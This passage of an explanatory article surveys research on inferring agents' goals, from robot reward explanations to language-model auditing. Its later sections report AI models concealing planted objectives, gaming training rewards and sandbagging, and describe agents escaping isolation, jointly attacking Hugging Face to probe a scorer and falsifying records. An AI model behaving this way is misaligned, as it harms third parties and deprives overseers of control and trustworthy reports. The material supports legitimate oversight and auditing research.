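| 1 with 0.8, and −0.6 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.025 |
| 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.6 | 1 bit | 0.745 |
| Each square separate | 2 bits | 0 |

The second and third maps are equally complex, but the second preserves nearly everything about the reward, while the third is hardly better than no map.

To find good groupings automatically, Sanneman and colleagues used the information bottleneck, a method that maximises

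$$I(Y;Z) - \mu\, I(X;Z)$$

where $X$ is the square, $Z$ is its region and $Y$ is its reward. The first term is how much the region reveals about the reward, the second is the complexity, and $\mu$ sets how heavily complexity counts against a map. As $\mu$ rises, squares with similar rewards merge into fewer regions. The researchers also made deliberately poor maps by grouping squares according to their row or column. This let them change the distortion without changing the complexity.

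One experiment used two reward functions. In the smooth grid, reward fell steadily with distance from one square. In the random grid, neighbouring squares had unrelated rewards. In a separate experiment, people moved around a grid collecting coloured samples, and rewards depended on colour instead of square. The reward changed with the amount of blue in each colour, either smoothly or in jumps.

Each experiment had 45 usable participants, who each saw one map for each of its two reward functions. They ranked features by importance and demonstrated the best path. They also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire in which people rate the demands of a task they have just done. The correlations were as follows:

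| | Random grid | Smooth grid | Colours, smooth reward | Colours, reward in jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and the ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and the demonstration score | −0.68 | −0.63 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

Sanneman and colleagues found a significant link between complexity and workload in both experiments when they combined the two reward functions in each and allowed for differences between people. On the grids, each extra bit of complexity raised workload by about 34 points from a starting value of 80. Raising the distortion from 0 to 0.2 lowered the expected demonstration score from about 1 to 0.58.

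Extra detail can improve understanding while making the task more tiring. When a map grouped squares by their true reward, adding regions reduced the distortion, and people understood the reward better. Adding regions to a map that grouped colours by how red they were, however, did little to reduce the distortion, so people had more to take in without learning much more about the reward.

This does not contradict the 2022 experiment, in which complexity went with poorer understanding, because the complexity there came from adding features to the reward function. In the workload study, the reward function stayed the same and only the description became more detailed.

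The ranking results may also reflect the maps more than the people. A correlation of −0.97 is so strong that participants were probably reading most of the answer off the heat map, so a less distorted map almost automatically gave them a better score. The scores are also hard to interpret. For every pair of features, the researchers listed which one the person ranked higher, and they made the same list for the true ranking. They then divided the number of entries the two lists shared by the number of distinct entries across both lists. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random guess gets about half the pairs right and scores about a third. On the grids, the expected score at zero distortion was only 0.35.

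### Simplifying without being told the answer

The best maps grouped squares by their true rewards, which an observer who only watches the agent doesn't know. Sanneman and colleagues say that making good abstractions without knowing the reward function is a problem for future work. An observer could still simplify by guessing which features belong together. If a robot's reward function has five weights with ten possible values each, treating mud and gravel as a single feature, rough ground, would reduce the candidate reward functions from 100,000 to 10,000.

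Her guess could also be wrong. If the true penalties are 5 for mud and 1 for gravel, she might settle on 3 for both. She would expect the robot to make a 2-move detour round a gravel square, but it would go straight over. She would also expect it to cross a muddy square to avoid a 4-move detour, but it would go round. She would notice the error if she collected more examples, but she would have to split the feature in two to fix it.

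People may find some groupings more natural than others. The ranking scores followed distortion more closely when reward varied smoothly, on the grids and with the colours. Sanneman and colleagues take this as some evidence that smooth reward functions are easier to explain through abstractions. A robot that loses more reward the closer it gets to a person might therefore be easier to summarise than one that loses reward on some squares with no visible pattern.

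### Memory and the number of features

One possible explanation for the effect of extra features is the limit of working memory, the small amount of information that people can keep in mind while they use it. This limit is commonly estimated at about four items. A reward function with five weights would exceed it, and an abstraction could help by combining several weights into one item. The 2022 results match this explanation, but they don't rule out another: extra features also give people more to calculate and compare.

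In the workload study, the grids on which people drew their paths included the heat map, so people didn't have to remember it while planning. More complex maps still went with a higher workload, so memory is unlikely to be the whole reason. A better test would vary the number of features and let half the participants take notes. If notes helped mainly when there were many features, that would be evidence for a memory limit. For now, experiments support the effect of extra features on people who receive explanations, but the role of memory is only plausible.

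### Unfamiliar features

Comparing the grids and colours suggests that features matter more when they are hard to interpret. People can see where a square is, but they don't normally judge a colour by the amount of blue in its digital code. In the colour experiment, the ranking scores were less closely related to distortion, and workload was higher. At 2 bits of complexity, the expected workload was about 235 with the colours and 147 on the grids.

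But the two experiments also differed in other ways. In the colour experiment, the explanation and the task were on separate grids, so people had to translate from one to the other before they could plan. Sanneman and colleagues think that this extra step and the difficulty of telling similar colours apart may have weakened the results. Different people also took part in each experiment. A cleaner test would keep the routes and rewards identical and change only whether a feature was familiar, such as mud, or less familiar, such as wheel grip.

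### Planning in larger environments

People can think only so many steps ahead, so they should find it harder to infer a reward function when the reason for an action lies many steps away. In the workload study, people's demonstrations followed the quality of the explanation less closely than their rankings did. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this is because demonstrating also required people to turn a reward function into a plan.

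That explanation is reasonable, but the study doesn't isolate planning. As with the mud penalties, people with different ideas of the reward can draw the same path, and some participants in the colour experiment found the best path by guessing. The researchers had checked in pilot studies that people could solve the tasks, because they didn't want to mistake poor planning for a failure to understand the reward. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they provide little evidence about environments too large for people to plan in.

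Sanneman varied the number of agents carrying out a set of tasks, and people rated the scenarios with more agents more favourably. She suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated ones. But the ratings were opinions of the scenarios, so they don't show that people understood the ones with more agents better.

To test planning depth directly, researchers could keep the same reward weights and lengthen only the delay between an action and its payoff.

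### Doing something else at the same time

Psychologists define mental workload as the relation between the resources a task demands and those a person has available. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in an earlier version of the workload paper, describe a widely used model that divides these resources into separate pools, based partly on how information arrives and how the person has to respond. Two tasks compete more if they draw on the same pool. On this model, someone watching a robot should have more trouble if she is also reading messages than if she is listening to them.

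The same paper explains that researchers can measure workload by how well people do on a second task. If people pack boxes more slowly when a robot's reward function gains a feature, the extra feature is using attention they need for packing. This method avoids relying on people's own ratings, which the workload study used.

Sanneman's thesis includes experiments that varied how many tasks people had to do when they received an explanation. Together with her other experiments, they suggest that giving people complete and direct information about a reward function increases their workload. A second task plausibly hinders people who infer the reward from actions. It may hinder them more than it hinders people who read an explanation, because they may look away just when the robot makes a revealing choice, while a reader can return to the explanation.

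### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have raised the difficulty step by step along each of these four lines while showing people only optimal actions. Ibs and colleagues came closest for the number of features. Their participants saw only optimal routes, but too few of the routes looked like copying to tell whether extra features led people to copy.

Such an experiment should measure how much the actions reveal as well as how well people do. If participants watch five routes whether the robot has two weights or eight, even a perfect observer will usually be less certain about the eight. People's scores could then drop because the routes provide too little evidence, not because of any limit on memory or planning. Researchers could have a computer infer the reward from the same five routes and compare its score with people's at each level of complexity. If the computer still did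 well with eight weights but people didn't, the routes contained enough information and people failed to extract it.

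## Can an agent make its reward easier to infer?

If a person can't work out a robot's reward function from the routes she happens to see, the robot could choose more helpful routes to show her. It could also let her know what it has learned so far, or simply state the reward function. Each remedy leaves her with different work to do:

| What the robot does | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|
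| Chooses which actions to show | Infer the weights and plan with them |
| Reveals its belief through questions or statements | Interpret them and decide what to teach next |
| Explains its reward | Plan with the weights |

### Motion that reveals a goal

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movements from legible ones. A movement is predictable if it is what people would expect from a robot whose goal they already know. It is legible if it lets people who don't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

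Suppose a yard has two doors on its north side. One is four moves north and one east of the robot, and the other is four moves north and one west. The robot wants the east door. It can make its five moves in any order without losing reward, but if it makes all four north moves first, an observer can't tell which door it wants until the last move. If it starts by going east, a noisy-rational observer with $\beta = 1$ is 88% sure after that step that it wants the east door, because the step would add two moves to a trip to the west door.

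Being legible doesn't make the agent less efficient here, but it often does. A robot arm reaching for the left of two cups might swing out to the left to make its choice obvious. Someone who assumes that the arm is moving optimally could conclude that it is avoiding something on the direct path. She would need to realise that the movement is a pedagogic action. Legible motion also helps her identify the arm's goal from a few possibilities, which is easier than inferring how bad mud is compared with an extra move.

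### Simple examples before hard ones

A robot can avoid this misunderstanding by always acting optimally and choosing only which situations to act in. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lee, Admoni and Simmons measured how informative a route is by how many sets of reward weights it rules out for an exact observer. They suspected that people would find the most informative routes too subtle at first, so they tried starting with easier ones.

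The researchers ran two online studies with 162 people in total. Participants learned about three simulated agents on small grids, including a delivery agent that avoided mud and one that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Coloured shapes stood in for mud and skateboards so that participants couldn't rely on their existing beliefs about them. The researchers told participants which features affected the reward, but not how heavily each was weighted. After watching the agents, participants drew the routes they thought were best through new grids.

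In one study, 54 people saw two or three routes for each agent. The routes gave one group little information about the agent's reward, a second group a medium amount, and a third as much as possible. The groups drew 67%, 65% and 61% of the test routes correctly, and the differences were not significant. People also tended to rate the more informative routes as less informative.

In the other study, 108 people saw five routes for each agent. Some saw routes ordered from easy to hard, some saw the reverse order, and some saw only highly informative routes. The groups did about equally well overall, and reversing the order made almost no difference. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only highly informative routes got 46% right, while those who had seen routes ordered from easy to hard got 34%. Lee and colleagues suggest that some people may have been copying, because the informative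 routes looked most like the hard tests.

Changing how the scenes looked had a clearer effect. The program could keep each scene similar to the one before and leave out irrelevant objects, or do the opposite. People who saw the simpler scenes got 45% of the hardest tests right, compared with 31% for the others, though there was no difference on the easier tests. They also rated the demonstrations as more puzzling and demanding. Participants couldn't watch earlier routes again, and some mistook two similar scenes for the same one and thought the agent had behaved inconsistently.

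The five routes gave an exact observer as much information as any number of routes could, but no group averaged above 50% on the hardest tests, so the errors must have come from how people drew inferences from the routes or planned new ones.

### Routes that people don't expect

In 2022, Lee and colleagues changed how the program judged a route. The new version kept a set of reward weights that the person might have in mind. For each possible demonstration, it sampled these weights, worked out the route a person would expect under each sample, and compared that route with the robot's. It then chose the demonstration that would rule out the most weights.

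For example, someone who has seen the delivery robot take a 2-move detour knows that mud is bad but not how bad. She might expect the robot to take a 4-move detour too. If it goes through the mud instead, she learns an upper limit on the penalty. A program that considers only one-action departures from the robot's route might not detect how informative going through the mud would be.

The researchers recruited 216 people and kept data from 212. As before, they told participants the features, so participants had to infer only the weights. Half saw routes that the new method had chosen, and half saw routes from the 2021 method. These were the percentages of test routes that they drew correctly:

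| | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 90% | 37% |
| New method | 83% | 44% |

Both differences were significant, but they roughly cancelled out, and the new method had no significant effect overall. People who learned from it reported more mental effort and replayed the demonstrations slightly more often.

The study also tested whether it helps to introduce features gradually, for example by showing trade-offs between mud and moves before adding recharge stations. This had no significant effect overall, perhaps because each task had only three features. But it seems to have prevented the drop on easy tests. With the new method, people who saw all the features together got 75% of the easy tests right, while those who saw them gradually got 91%. The gradual group also reported the most mental effort of any group.

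By the end, an observer making exact inferences could have narrowed the weights equally well from any group's routes. The differences between groups therefore came from how people learned from the routes, not from how much information the routes contained. None of these methods is designed to teach an observer which features matter.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

If the routes are fixed in advance, a person may be shown new ones before understanding the earlier ones. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore had the program test people during the lesson. The program starts with many guesses about the weights a person has in mind, then updates them after each demonstration and answer. Suppose a woman draws a route through mud where the robot should make a 2-move detour. The program infers that she thinks the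 penalty for mud is less than 2, shows her the correct route and another detour, and tests her again. If she is still wrong, it keeps testing and correcting her until she gets one right.

The analysis included 204 people in three equal groups. One group only watched demonstrations. Another also took tests and saw the correct answers. The third got tests, answers and extra lessons on whatever they got wrong. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group.

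On the final tests, people who had only watched lost an average of 0.42 points of reward compared with the best routes. The group with tests and answers lost 0.29. The group with extra lessons lost 0.24, which is 43% less than people who only watched and the only significant difference between the groups. Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task, in which the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Picking up the skateboard is worthwhile only if it is near enough and the goal is far enough away, so this trade-off is harder to learn than avoiding mud.

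This benefit is larger than the one from reordering demonstrations, but its cause is uncertain. People had to draw routes in the final tests, and everyone except those who only watched had practised this with corrections. The practice may have made them better at planning without helping them infer the weights more accurately. The group that got tests and answers did nearly as well as the group that also got extra lessons, so much of the benefit could have come from practice. People who received extra lessons didn't rate their understanding any higher than the others did.

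Narayan tried showing people mistakes on purpose. This could help an observer who learned nothing from the robot's detour because she never noticed the muddy shortcut. If the robot shows her the shortcut and says it is wrong, she no longer has to think of the alternative herself.

In Narayan's experiment, 12 people had to say what was wrong with incorrect routes and then correct them. These routes came from common errors that people had made in the 2024 study. Another 13 people predicted routes and explained their predictions, and a control group of 14 only predicted. Of these 39 people, 30 took a second test about a day later.

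The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many routes they got right, how much reward they lost, how well they thought they understood or how demanding they found the task. Narayan still claims that wrong examples and explanations improve retention, because the two groups that gave explanations improved on average between the tests while the control group got worse. With only 8 to 12 people returning in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.59$ for correct routes and 0.23 for lost reward).

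### Questions that reveal what a robot has learned

A robot that is still learning a reward function can't yet teach the correct one, but the person teaching it may want to know what it believes so far. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) studies robots that learn by showing a person two movements and asking which she prefers. She also learns something about the robot from the question.

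Suppose a robot knows that a woman wants the dishes stacked but doesn't know how high to carry them. The robot might learn the most by asking her to compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that leaves them elsewhere, but she may then think it hasn't learned to stack them. If both movements stack the dishes and only the height varies, she can tell what the robot still needs to learn.

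Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's belief by a list of numbers, $z$. For each feature, such as height, $z$ contains the average and the spread of what the robot would do if it acted on its current belief. They assume that a person expects the robot's questions to resemble this behaviour:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto e^{-\lVert(\mu_Q,\,\sigma_Q) - z\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and spread of the features in question $Q$. Say that we measure both height and distance from the stack on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot that knows where the dishes go has an average distance of 0 and a spread of 0. A robot that doesn't know might have 0.5 for both. In either case, the height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. If the robot asks about two movements that both end at the stack, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches the first belief exactly and misses the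 second by a squared distance of 0.5. An observer who started with even odds would be 62% sure that the robot knows where the dishes go, and 82% sure after three such questions. (This assumes that the formula has the same normalising constant for both beliefs.)

The robot chooses questions by adding two quantities: how much it expects to learn from the answer, and how much probability the person would then give to its true $z$. As it learns her preferences, it has less left to learn from her answers, and its questions reveal more about $z$.

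In an online test, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions chosen only to be revealing. The arm could be unsure about its height, its distance from a ball, or whether to finish above a bowl. After seeing three questions at a time, people on average correctly judged which features the arm was unsure about. In a second survey of 50 people, questions that varied several features together worked about as well as questions that varied one at a time.

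The researchers then compared robots that balanced the two aims with robots that asked only the most informative questions. Ten people taught both kinds in person. They found the balanced questions easier and more revealing, and thought both robots had learned their preferences about equally well. The statistical analysis appears to treat repeated answers from the same person as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

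Another ten people taught a robot arm to sort cups onto shelves. Habibian and colleagues had secretly prevented it from learning one of the task's three features, which cup to pick up. With balanced questions, people recognised that the arm had learned only the other two features. With purely informative questions, they were unsure about all three. The same people also taught an arm to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. They usually stopped after about six balanced questions, but answered all twelve when the questions were purely informative.

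These results suggest that people can follow a robot's belief, at least roughly, if the robot helps them. But participants knew which features the robot might be unsure about. They also judged only how well it had learned each feature, not the probability it gave to each possible reward function.

### Statements of what a robot has understood

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies robots that several people take turns teaching. Each teacher misses the others' lessons, so her idea of what the robot believes goes out of date.

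They measure this gap in bits, where ruling out half of the remaining reward functions counts as one bit. Suppose that while the teacher is absent, someone else's lesson rules out three quarters of the remaining reward functions. The teacher is now two bits behind. If she then gives a lesson that she expects to rule out three quarters of what she thinks remains, it may rule out only reward functions the robot has already discarded, in which case the robot learns nothing.

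The robot can bring the teacher up to date by showing her two arrangements of objects and marking the one it believes is better. In one version, this marked pair summarises the robot's average belief. In the other, the robot also keeps a model of what she thinks it knows, and from the marked pairs consistent with its own belief, it chooses the one that would correct her the most. In a simple example from Mirenzi and Admoni, the teacher is two bits behind. The pair chosen to correct her makes up both bits, while the summary makes up 0.68 bits.

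They tested this with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants alternated with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final belief was closer to the correct arrangement when it made targeted statements than when it gave summaries or said nothing. Both effects were small (0.24 and 0.30, on a standard scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium).

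The final belief also depended on the simulated teacher's lessons. Measured only by what the robot gained from participants' own lessons, targeted statements were significantly better than no statements but not significantly better than summaries ($p = 0.48$). A plain summary may therefore give a teacher most of the benefit of targeted statements.

One possible reason is that the targeted version relies on the robot's model of the person. The robot assumes that she updates on her own lessons as it does and fully absorbs each statement. If she overlooks the cup's new position because the fork has also moved, the robot will think she knows something she doesn't.

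### Telling people about the reward

If a robot states its reward function, an observer doesn't have to infer it. But different kinds of explanation give the observer different information. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a strategy-game experiment in which people benefited significantly only when they saw both saliency maps, which showed what the agent was attending to, and reward bars, which broke down the reward it expected.

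Reward bars for the delivery robot, with a mud penalty of 3, would show these numbers:

| Route | Moves | Mud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the mud | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Around it | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The bars cover both the robot's route and the alternative, so the observer doesn't have to think of the shortcut herself. But they show expected totals rather than weights. A mud bar of −6 could mean one muddy square with a penalty of 6 or two with a penalty of 3 each, and she has to look at the yard to tell which. This may be one reason to combine reward bars with something that shows what the agent is responding to.

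A robot can also explain what it doesn't know. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns to carry coffee from a person's demonstrations. She always keeps the cup upright, but her distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup. In their model, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

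$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $\phi_i$ and $\beta_i$ is how carefully the person attends to it. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever the weight is.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To judge whether a feature varies enough, it compares the demonstrations with simulated ones in which the feature either did or didn't matter. It then tells her, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. If she keeps well away from the laptop this time, it learns that the distance matters.

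Merker and colleagues tested this with people who taught a real robot arm. Participants gave more informative corrections when the robot named the features it was uncertain about than when they got no guidance or only watched its behaviour. This favours telling people over letting them watch. However, the study measured what the robot learned from the corrections, so it doesn't show how accurately participants could have described the robot's belief.

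### What an explanation leaves out

The laptop message is useful because people understand the feature "distance to the laptop". Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of relevant features, which a language model can help to choose, and it can't ask about anything that isn't on the list. Lee and colleagues point out that some features, such as aggressiveness in driving, are hard to define. A car could list the accelerations and distances it uses to measure aggressiveness, but a passenger might not recognise that list as what she means by the word.

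A true explanation can also fail to match what drives the robot's behaviour. The half-trained robot, for example, avoids the mud because it once got stuck there. Someone who learns that its mud penalty is only 1 will expect it to take the muddy route. Reward bars based on the robot's value estimates would lead that person to expect the detour, but would also make mud look worse than it is.

Even when the robot acts optimally, the person has to work out what it will do. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot's policy better when they see demonstrations as well as the numerical reward function.

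Combining the two also lets people check the explanation. If a robot says that mud is as bad as 3 moves, they can look for choices that depend on this number. The robot should take a 2-move detour around a muddy square but not a 4-move one. If it takes the longer detour, they may not know whether the stated penalty is wrong, the robot has misjudged the route, or it is avoiding something else, but they know not to rely on the explanation alone.

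## Can people tell what a language model is pursuing from what it does?

The delivery robot's mud penalty is a number that its developers chose, so an observer who puts it at 3 is either right or wrong. A language model, a program that writes text and can operate a computer by writing commands, may have no exact reward function. Its developers know what they rewarded during training, but training only adjusts the model until its behaviour earns reward. The finished model doesn't have to represent that reward or pursue it. The observer can still ask which goal, if any, best predicts what the model will do in new situations.

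Even the training reward can be less clear than it sounds, because it often comes from people's judgements. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded both grasping the ball and appearing to grasp it. Lang and Forré suggest modelling what the evaluators believed they saw, so that developers learn that they like grasping rather than hands in front of balls. They admit that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely, or even list the features that people have in mind.

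### One behaviour, two goals

A trained agent can end up with a goal its developers didn't intend. In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent is still competent in the new environment but appears to be optimising a different reward from the one in training.

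An observer who saw only the training levels couldn't have predicted this, because an agent that pursues coins and an agent that heads for the right-hand end behave identically there. Every reward the agent received also fitted both goals, and it seems to have learned the easier one.

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't pursuing coins, but not what it was pursuing instead, which might have been the tall wall at the end of each level. Further experiments favoured "move right" over "move to the wall", but that describes only the actor, the component that chooses actions. The critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value being at the wall, so someone who could look inside the agent for its goal would have found two different goals.

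An agent can also come to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned it nothing.

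To distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely failing, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path $\tau$. One is that it is pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that it is a "device" $d$, a policy that nobody has optimised for anything:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

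Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or device. If the first sum is larger on average, the policy counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

Suppose an agent makes ten moves to the right, with four directions available each time. A device that moves at random would do this about once in a million tries. If there are 20 equally likely destinations, and an agent heading for this one would take this path half the time, the goal-directed explanation gives the path a probability of 1 in 40. But a device that always moves right would take the path every time. If such devices have a prior probability above 1 in 40, they are the more likely explanation. In CoinRun, always pressing right would presumably get the agent killed, which is evidence for a goal. A language model's behaviour is often more ambiguous. A model that always flatters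 people could be pursuing their approval or could just have a habit of flattery.

More varied training can prevent the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. In a maze game, though, agents relied on the reward's usual location until its position in training varied over quite a large area.

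Variety helps an observer too. She learns more from one level with the coin in the middle than from thousands of ordinary levels. But she won't think of testing this unless she suspects that the agent might be heading for the right-hand end rather than the coin. With a language model, the equivalent of moving the coin could be a change to almost anything about a conversation.

### Searching for a hidden objective

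An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system. Researchers can test whether audits work by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which teams had to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify them.

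People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025) therefore built automated investigators and tested them on the model from Marks and colleagues' game. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, extends this approach to 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or encouraging users to become emotionally attached to it. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing how a model like them behaves. The researchers then gave each model either milder or stronger training against confessing.

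The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them captured the behaviour. These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
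| Chat, and messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, and replies whose opening words the investigator's side had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of test conversations by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, another model wrote a varied batch of inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same three methods did no better than chat.

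Conversation alone was enough to identify behaviours that appear all the time, such as flattery, but was much less useful for behaviours that depend on the situation. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator who never claims to work there can talk to this model indefinitely without seeing anything odd. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it invented users who said they were from Anthropic. Among models with the milder training against confessing, the investigator used this method to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when the model had learned it from documents, and in 14 of 16 when it had learned it from conversations.

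None of the tools let the investigator search the training data, but the invented users in effect revealed part of it. Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity helped less consistently. With the milder training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with these tools for models that had learned from documents, but stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, investigators with these tools did between three and four percentage points worse than those with only chat.

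Part of the problem is that investigators can see relevant evidence without thinking of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An inspection tool picked up activity related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for an attempt to please the user. Participants in the maze experiments didn't have this problem because they chose among three letters.

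A tool can also lead investigators to the wrong hypothesis. The auditing program that produced the summaries mostly tested high-stakes sabotage. Half of the investigators that read its summaries then tested ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which investigators limited to chat almost never raised. The attempt to make models honest was worse, because many of the models confessed to faults they didn't have. So a model's statements about its own goals need checking even when it seems to be confessing.

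AuditBench had no human auditors, so its success rates don't measure how well people would do. Its models may also be unusually easy to audit, since narrow training of this kind can leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually. An investigator can also get full marks for noticing that a model "gets more enthusiastic over time", which describes its policy, without knowing what goal, if any, it is pursuing.

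Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark could not test whether investigators would falsely accuse a harmless model. Anthropic has used a blind game that also tests for false accusations, in which a person working with an automated investigator had to predict which of five models were saboteurs. Three were saboteurs and two were harmless.

### Inferring a motive from records

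An auditor can test a guess about what a model is pursuing by starting another conversation with it, but people investigating an incident may have only the records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on tasks that involved breaking into software, and some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the tasks.

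METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the automated scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

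The attack fits either motive, since private files from earlier attempts could contain solutions or clues about scoring. It also looks pointless, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers that their tasks asked for. Their reasoning shows that they kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting an answer in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check. The investigators had to infer a belief and a desire together, like the people who watched the student walk past the Korean food truck, but these agents had written their mistaken belief down.

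To compare motives, METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every reason it found:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
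| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two tags, so the tags can't show which motive mattered more. The AI system also judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that some agents looking for records may have wanted them for other reasons.

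METR didn't have time to check the tags in detail. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so people could read only a small part of the evidence themselves. The AI analysts made mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of an analyst lying but couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small tests.

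OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind the other 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't run the kind of experiment that settled the question in CoinRun. With access to the model, they could have given it a full description of the scorer, for example. If it had then left Hugging Face alone, that would have been much stronger evidence of its motive than any number of tags.

The records are also ambiguous about whether the agents cared about one another. Some ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the group. One that still had a large budget reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agents may have valued each other's success. But they may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover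 investigating how the behaviour arose in training.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised that narrow scope, OpenAI's power to redact the report, and the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. The conclusion about the scorer seems reasonable as an account of what most of the agents were trying to do that week, but it is much weaker evidence about what the same model would pursue elsewhere.

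### What written reasoning adds

METR could examine more than the agents' actions because many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A model's action shows which option it chose, and its reasoning may also show which alternatives it considered, what it believed about them and why it rejected them. The observer of the delivery robot had to think of the muddy shortcut herself, but a robot that reasoned in writing might have mentioned it.

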